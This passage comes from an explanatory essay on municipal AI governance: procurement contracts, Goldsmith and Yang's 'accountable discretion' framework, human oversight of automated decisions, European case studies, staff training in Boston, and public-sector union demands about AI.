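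Some cities have found better ways to catch these tools. Of the seven cities, three had set up an AI review separate from formal purchasing, and one required a contract even for donations. Kim and Kesari report that San José's privacy office sorts requests by risk. It approves low-risk systems quickly. For high-risk ones, it carries out an impact assessment and requires the vendor to complete a fact sheet.

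The interviews strongly support Goldsmith's point that sellers know more than buyers. Vendors refused to tell cities how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups, or whether they would train their models on city data. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for their R-squared value, a measure of how closely a model fits the data, but didn't know what value would be good. Another city found that its contract entitled it to only five support calls.

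### What governments actually sign

In a study published in June 2026, Kim and Kesari examined state contracts instead of city ones. They classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and about 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

One strong clause on bias could be enough for a contract, but only about 90 of the 3,771 provisions (2.4%) covered fairness and accountability, so more than half of the 215 contracts had none. Boilerplate can also matter for bias. Kim and Kesari count indemnification clauses as boilerplate, but a procurement specialist told Johnson and colleagues that he negotiates these clauses to settle whether the vendor pays if someone sues the city for bias.

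The study also suggests a problem with cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates terms and others adopt them. In a separate collection of more than 600 state AI contracts, Kim and Kesari found that over four-fifths had gone through one cooperative program, NASPO ValuePoint. Omissions in the first contract can therefore spread to dozens of governments, as can good clauses, so that contract is the most important one to get right. An AI tool that drafts RFPs from old contracts could copy the same omissions.

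Contracts in that collection lasted seven years on average. Goldsmith complains that cities take longer to buy technology than the technology lasts, and seven-year terms add to the problem. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud from 2013 to 2015. Kim and Kesari found that neither the original contract nor the ten-year contract for the replacement system had meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits.

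### Partnership or binding conditions

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, takes a harder line than Goldsmith. Its *Attach Strong Conditions to Government Procurement of AI Technology* calls for legally enforceable conditions that give a government grounds to reject or void a contract if the vendor can't meet them. Goldsmith and Yang's column instead emphasizes long-term collaboration and doesn't mention penalties.

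Like AI Now, Goldsmith and Gardner want contracts to include binding rules on data and a right to terminate. The two sides differ more on expertise. AI Now argues that outsourcing reduces a government's own technical skill. Goldsmith would make up for a lack of skill by hiring outside advisers, which could make that problem worse.

The interviews give AI Now's position some support. One IT director refused to buy a product after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. She could refuse because her city required AI reviews and gave her the authority to reject purchases. Where reviewers lacked that authority, many purchases went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards. But employees described struggling to turn off AI features in software their cities depended on. A city can't credibly threaten to void a contract if it can't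 function without the vendor, so AI Now's conditions would work best alongside Goldsmith's advice on making vendors replaceable.

Goldsmith's later work complicates his case for procurement. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, he and Yang cite the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger to warn that governments risk handing value judgments to the people who design the algorithms if they treat AI as a technical purchase rather than as policymaking.

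In fraud detection, for example, someone has to decide how many honest applicants a system may wrongly flag for each cheat it catches. Under progressive delivery, city staff and the vendor could easily treat that as a technical setting and decide it during the design phase. Jamieson includes public consultation in that phase, which would help if the city asked residents about the error rate and not just the look of the website. Goldsmith and Gardner also want the officials who run a program, rather than lawyers or purchasing staff, to lead the buying.

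Strict contract terms don't solve this by themselves, because a vendor that must show it manages bias "effectively" may get to choose the measure. A city council could keep that choice by debating and setting the acceptable error rate before the city issues the RFP. The contract could then hold the vendor to that rate.

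## Keeping people in charge and preparing the workforce

A contract can hold a vendor to an acceptable error rate, but an employee still has to decide what to do when software flags a particular restaurant or family. Goldsmith's fullest answer is "accountable discretion", which means letting public employees use more judgment while keeping their decisions open to review. He and Yang develop the idea in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*. Its forerunner, *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI*, came out in February 2024, and the journal *Urban Governance* accepted the finished paper in February 2026.

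### Why discretion and accountability seem to conflict

Scholars usually describe a trade-off between discretion and accountability. If an inspector must fine every violation, an auditor only has to check whether she did. If she can give a warning instead, the auditor has to judge whether her choice was reasonable, and two good inspectors may choose differently. But strict rules block sensible decisions and can make frontline staff less willing to carry out a policy.

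In *Government AI, the Road to More Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability* (Vital City, April 2026), Goldsmith gives examples from his time as deputy mayor. New Yorkers asked him whether the city could give older people more time to cross a wide street, but the traffic engineering manual did not allow it. A restaurant owner in Queens was furious about a fine for leaving his mozzarella out of the refrigerator while he made pizzas. Goldsmith blames reformers of a century ago, who responded to the corruption of Tammany Hall, New York's old political machine, with too many rules.

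Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI can increase both discretion and accountability. It takes over routine work and brings relevant data to the person deciding, so a traffic engineer could look up crash records and pedestrian counts in seconds and adjust the signal. It also leaves a record of who decided what and why, which supervisors can search for patterns, as in Goldsmith's health inspector example. Residents can use chatbots and public data to question what an agency did. The paper's diagram shows AI pushing the trade-off boundary outward, so a city can have more of both discretion and accountability than before, though on the new boundary it still has to choose how much of each it wants.

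In the crossing example, though, the engineer had the data she needed, but the manual prevented the change. An AI tool wouldn't remove that obstacle. The city has to rewrite the manual first, and AI makes that safer by letting someone check how engineers use their new freedom.

The checking can also flag people by chance. Goldsmith says that an inspector who issues warnings at twice the rate of her peers in similar neighborhoods should get a "coaching conversation". Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors normally issue warnings on 10% of visits. An inspector who makes 50 visits will issue five on average, but has about a 2.5% chance of issuing ten or more by luck. In a department of 100 identical inspectors, the software would flag two or three who had done nothing unusual. After 200 visits each, luck would almost never double anyone's rate, so a city should wait for enough cases before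 it draws conclusions.

Even a real difference between inspectors may not be a problem, because the one who gives the most warnings may be using her discretion best. If inspectors learn that standing out leads to a talk with the boss, they will start to act alike, and the city will in effect have its rigid rule back.

Goldsmith and Yang cite a similar case in Brazil, where commanders of an environmental police force used GPS and dashboards to follow patrols in real time. Officers said they began to favor what the dashboards measured, such as how often they patrolled, over their own reading of a situation. Goldsmith and Yang acknowledge that such monitoring can narrow professional judgment. Goldsmith told Harvard Kennedy School that AI oversight "cannot become surveillance" and that governments need clear limits on monitoring, but he didn't say what the limits should be.

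### Which decisions need a person

One of the paper's five principles is that human judgment must remain the final authority. Goldsmith and Yang suggest three ways to put this into practice.

A city should sort its decisions by their stakes, their ethical implications and how easily it can reverse them. It should then write down whether a person approves each decision ("human in the loop") or watches the system and steps in when necessary ("human on the loop"). The paper has no worked example, but parking permits and food benefits show how the stakes can differ. The city can issue a wrongly refused permit the next day, but if software wrongly stops a food benefit, a family may go hungry before anyone notices. The stakes can also depend on the answer, so a city might let software approve benefits but require a person to approve any refusal.

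Goldsmith sets a stricter standard in his article for Vital City, where he urges mayors to show that "humans remain in the loop at every decision point". The paper's version is better because someone who has to approve hundreds of trivial decisions a day will soon stop reading them, and may bring the same habit to the serious ones. Goldsmith himself would let machines answer routine calls.

The city should also review its systems regularly. Goldsmith and Yang recommend impact assessments, standard documents describing how a model works, algorithm registers, and periodic checks for drift, which is a loss of accuracy as conditions change. They warn that documents can give false assurance if the auditors aren't independent or rigorous.

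Finally, employees should be able to question or override an output without penalty, and to record their reasons. A review committee or ethics board would handle disputed cases. This is good advice, but asking for reasons only when employees disagree makes it easier to agree. A busy caseworker could accept a score with one click but would have to write a paragraph to reject it. To reduce the pressure to agree, a city could ask for a short reason in a random sample of cases where the employee agreed, or have caseworkers enter their own view before they see the score.

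Written reasons also help separate good overrides from bad ones. The 2024 forerunner counts it as an abuse of discretion when an employee resists a policy goal merely because she disagrees with it. Without written reasons, a caseworker who justifiably overrides a score because it missed a recent hospital stay may look the same in the data as one who rejects every score because she dislikes the program.

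The other four principles cover the conditions that make this possible:

- Employees in every role should benefit from AI, including those without a technical background.
- Governments should reform civil service rules and union agreements so that agencies can adapt.
- Cities should protect personal data and keep their records accurate and usable across departments.
- Residents should be able to understand the systems that affect them and influence how they work.

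### What happened in Valencia, Denmark and Sweden

The paper's main cases come from Europe. In Spain, the regional government of Valencia used a set of algorithms called SALER to look for irregularities in public purchasing. Goldsmith and Yang report that civil servants treated its alerts as starting points and could override them. They call the outputs explainable in one passage, but in another they report that inspectors had trouble interpreting the model's logic and were unsure who was responsible. That uncertainty is a serious problem because accountable discretion depends on knowing who made a decision. The original study, by Criado, Valero and Villodre, used interviews and documents, and cautiously concluded that some factors "might be linked" to positive effects on civil servants' discretion.

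Denmark's employment agency built a model that predicts which newly unemployed people are at risk of long-term unemployment. Goldsmith and Yang report that caseworkers discussed its scores with one another and could reject them, but that the scores also drew their attention to "easier" clients at the expense of those who needed more help. The pattern was unfair even though a person made every decision. Checking cases one at a time would probably miss it, but a supervisor could find it by comparing how much help different groups received. The case therefore supports Goldsmith's argument for reviewing patterns.

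The evidence that AI increases discretion is weaker. It comes from *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021), which mostly studied AI that caseworkers imagined using. About 35 caseworkers attended a workshop and voted on how an algorithm might help with a fictional 40-year-old client who had arthritis and early signs of depression. The researchers also conducted a few interviews and nine hours of observation. They found that caseworkers struggled to understand the real model's predictions and were unsure of its value.

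The votes are still useful for sorting decisions. Nine of 23 caseworkers would let an algorithm decide whether to request medical records, and the other 14 would take its advice. Seven of 21 wanted no algorithm involved in deciding whether to move the client to a less demanding internship. But the interviews showed that requesting records is less simple than it seems, because some clients see it as a breach of trust, and asking at the wrong time can damage the relationship. A city that sorts decisions from an office chart could easily mistake a sensitive decision for a simple one, so it should ask the staff who make those decisions.

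The most encouraging case is in Sweden, where two municipalities, Mölndal and Malmö, automated routine steps in handling applications for social assistance. Goldsmith and Yang report that caseworkers in Mölndal could concentrate more on clients, and those in Malmö had time for more follow-up meetings. Caseworkers helped design the automated rules and kept the final say in cases that needed professional judgment. *The Role of Discretion from the Perspective of Social Work Professionalism*, Svensson's related study of five municipalities, also found that automation can leave more time for meetings, and that caseworkers felt more secure in using their discretion.

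But the paper acknowledges that the Swedish software mostly followed fixed rules and didn't learn from data. None of the three cases involved generative AI, which Goldsmith and Yang expect to change government most. The cases are decent evidence that discretion can survive automation, a more modest claim than that AI increases both discretion and accountability.

### How to test the idea

The paper is conceptual, and its authors chose illustrative cases from other people's research. According to its contribution statement, Goldsmith and Yang both developed the concept, Yang did the formal analysis and wrote the original draft, and Goldsmith supervised, reviewed and edited. In an earlier abstract, Goldsmith and Yang wrote that AI can augment discretion "without sacrificing accountability". The published abstract devotes more space to risks, including biased data, opaque algorithms and responsibility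 split among too many people.

Goldsmith and Yang ask other researchers to test their framework. Surveys and interviews would measure how much freedom officials feel they have and whether they find the arrangement fair. Records from systems such as Boston's 311 service would show how long decisions took, who approved them and how often staff overrode a recommendation. Goldsmith and Yang also want to know when AI oversight helps or constrains professional judgment, and how documentation changes people's views of who is responsible.

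These are sensible measures, but none directly shows whether residents get better decisions. Inspectors might feel freer and document everything even if more diners get food poisoning. To test Goldsmith's promise to residents as well as the effect on staff, a city could introduce the system in some inspection districts before others, then compare repeat violations, illness complaints and successful appeals.

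### What Boston's employees said

An employee can't sensibly override a system she doesn't understand. Goldsmith and Yang also worry that AI will mostly help people who are already good with data, and so shift power from frontline workers to managers and central offices. They want governments to audit skills across the whole organization, then offer separate training for managers, analysts and frontline staff, with mentors to spread what people learn.

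Boston surveyed its employees in spring 2025, excluding the schools, police, fire, public health and library departments. According to the City of Boston, more than 20% of those surveyed responded. About six in ten respondents had tried generative AI, and one in four used it weekly at work. Seventy-eight percent were interested in learning to use it for their jobs, and they preferred live sessions to self-paced courses.

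These figures probably overstate interest, because people who care about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. If exactly 20% responded, the 78% who wanted to learn would be only about 16% of the employees who were sent the survey, and nobody knows what the 80% who didn't respond think. The survey also left out police officers and public health staff, whose discretion can matter most to residents.

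The answers about confidence are more useful for planning. Forty-two percent of respondents reported lower confidence with new digital tools, and 25% were similarly unsure about search engines. Someone who doubts her ability to use a search engine is unlikely to challenge a computer's incorrect assessment of a family. Boston now requires training before employees get its AI tools, but one course may not be enough for staff who lack this confidence. The staff did recognize the main danger, inaccuracy, which concerned 68.5% of them, about twice the share concerned about losing jobs (33.1%).

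Carrie Bishop of Bloomberg Philanthropies, a guest on Data-Smart City Solutions' *City Leadership in the AI Era*, said that employees want to know how AI will help them before they show up for training. San Francisco gave every employee Microsoft's Copilot, but she, like Goldsmith, prefers to start with a specific problem. Goldsmith gave the example of Chicago's data analytics center, which was attracting little interest because agencies had no time for data. Its director asked each agency for a problem that data might solve, and the first was how to predict where rats would appear.

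Charlotte, North Carolina, has gone further for one group of employees by requiring its IT staff to earn certifications in AI and cloud computing, according to GovTech's *Charlotte, N.C., Requires AI, Cloud Certifications for IT Staff* (2026). This fits the paper's advice on role-specific training, but IT staff are probably the easiest group to train, and they don't make decisions such as whom to fine.

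### Changing jobs and the rules around them

Many government job descriptions don't include overseeing data or evaluating models, and union contracts can limit a manager's power to reassign duties. A city may therefore buy a system that needs human review but have no employee assigned to do it. Goldsmith and Yang want governments to add these duties to job descriptions and set up teams from several departments to test new tools. They also suggest adding pilot clauses to labor agreements, which would allow temporary experiments while protecting job security.

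A mayor can't make all these changes alone. Goldsmith notes in Vital City that state and local statutes, along with decades of litigation, govern civil service procedures, and that union leaders will need persuading. He told Harvard Kennedy School he worries that governments treat AI mainly as a procurement issue when they should be rethinking how they organize work. Chu and Rouault (2026) likewise argue in *Between Hype and Reality* that progress with AI depends on the strength of the workers and operations supporting it. Chu was chief of staff to Boston Mayor Michelle Wu.

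Goldsmith returned to the subject of labor in November 2026 in *Union Members and Bots, Holding Hands*, an article about the bargain he thinks cities should strike with their unions over AI. He begins with Mamdani's new committee on modernizing the civil service. New York's budget office projects gaps totaling more than $23 billion for fiscal years 2028 to 2030, not counting the cost of universal childcare or free buses. Goldsmith thinks technology offers an alternative to raising taxes or cutting services, because a city can use it to "deliver better services at lower cost".

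In April, Goldsmith had emphasized that AI would give employees more time for judgment. AI can both improve services and lower costs, but the same saved hour can't do both. If AI saves a caseworker an hour a day, she can spend it with clients, or the city can eventually employ fewer caseworkers. Unions have good reason to ask which the city intends before they agree to new work rules.

### What unions want

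In Austin, Texas, a local of the public employees' union AFSCME helped shape a city council resolution on AI. The union says the city must consult affected employees and their union before an AI system eliminates or drastically changes their jobs. The resolution also requires human oversight, bans continuous surveillance, and protects workers from AI-based productivity scoring. It gives them notice of AI systems and a right to appeal decisions that AI influenced.

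New York's District Council 37, a large union of city employees, wants a say when agencies adopt AI. Its executive director, Henry Garrido, told a state senate committee in January 2026 that a state contractor's AI program had wrongly processed more than 30,000 benefit cases, and that members worked overtime to fix them. Rodriguez quotes his testimony in *Making AI Work for Labor*, an article in the union's magazine. If Garrido is right, the program moved work onto the employees it was supposed to help, and a city should include the cost of that work when it calculates savings.

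Garrido also said that a biased algorithm at the city's child welfare agency undermined social workers' expertise. If he meant the model in the city's inventory, the criticism of bias may be fair, but it is less clear that the model undermined their expertise, because the agency says reviewers and investigators never see the model's scores.

The union has also turned to legislation. A state law signed in 2025 bars state agencies from using automated decision-making in public services unless a law explicitly authorizes it. In early 2026, Rodriguez reported that a bill awaiting the governor's signature would extend requirements, including human oversight and regular impact assessments, to cities and counties. Another bill, still in committee, would restrict electronic monitoring at work. By October, New York City was developing its own strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers, according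 to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

Goldsmith and Yang already agree with much of this. They want human oversight, impact assessments, ways to challenge a decision, and close dialogue with unions that protects job security. But they mainly want to loosen labor agreements so that governments can experiment, while the unions want the agreements to place new restrictions on how governments use AI.

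The hardest conflict is probably over monitoring. The supervisor Goldsmith describes needs AI to compare how inspectors use their discretion, and an inspector could reasonably see that as the scoring her union opposes. A city could agree to examine inspectors' fairness and consistency but not their speed, and to have a person investigate before disciplining anyone. This would preserve most of what Goldsmith wants, since his examples concern unfair fines and unusual warnings, not slow inspectors.

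Some unions want more than consultation. In Michigan, a labor relations specialist for a state employees' union argued that when AI does work a civil servant would otherwise do, the state is subcontracting and should follow its contracting rules. The free-market Mackinac Center's *Should government unions have the power to block AI?* (2026) opposes making governments seek union permission, arguing that policymakers shouldn't judge technology by whether it preserves existing jobs. A union veto could protect a two-month permit process that serves nobody well, but consulting workers can improve an automated system. In Sweden, caseworkers worked with IT staff to adjust the automated rules when the software misclassified applications.
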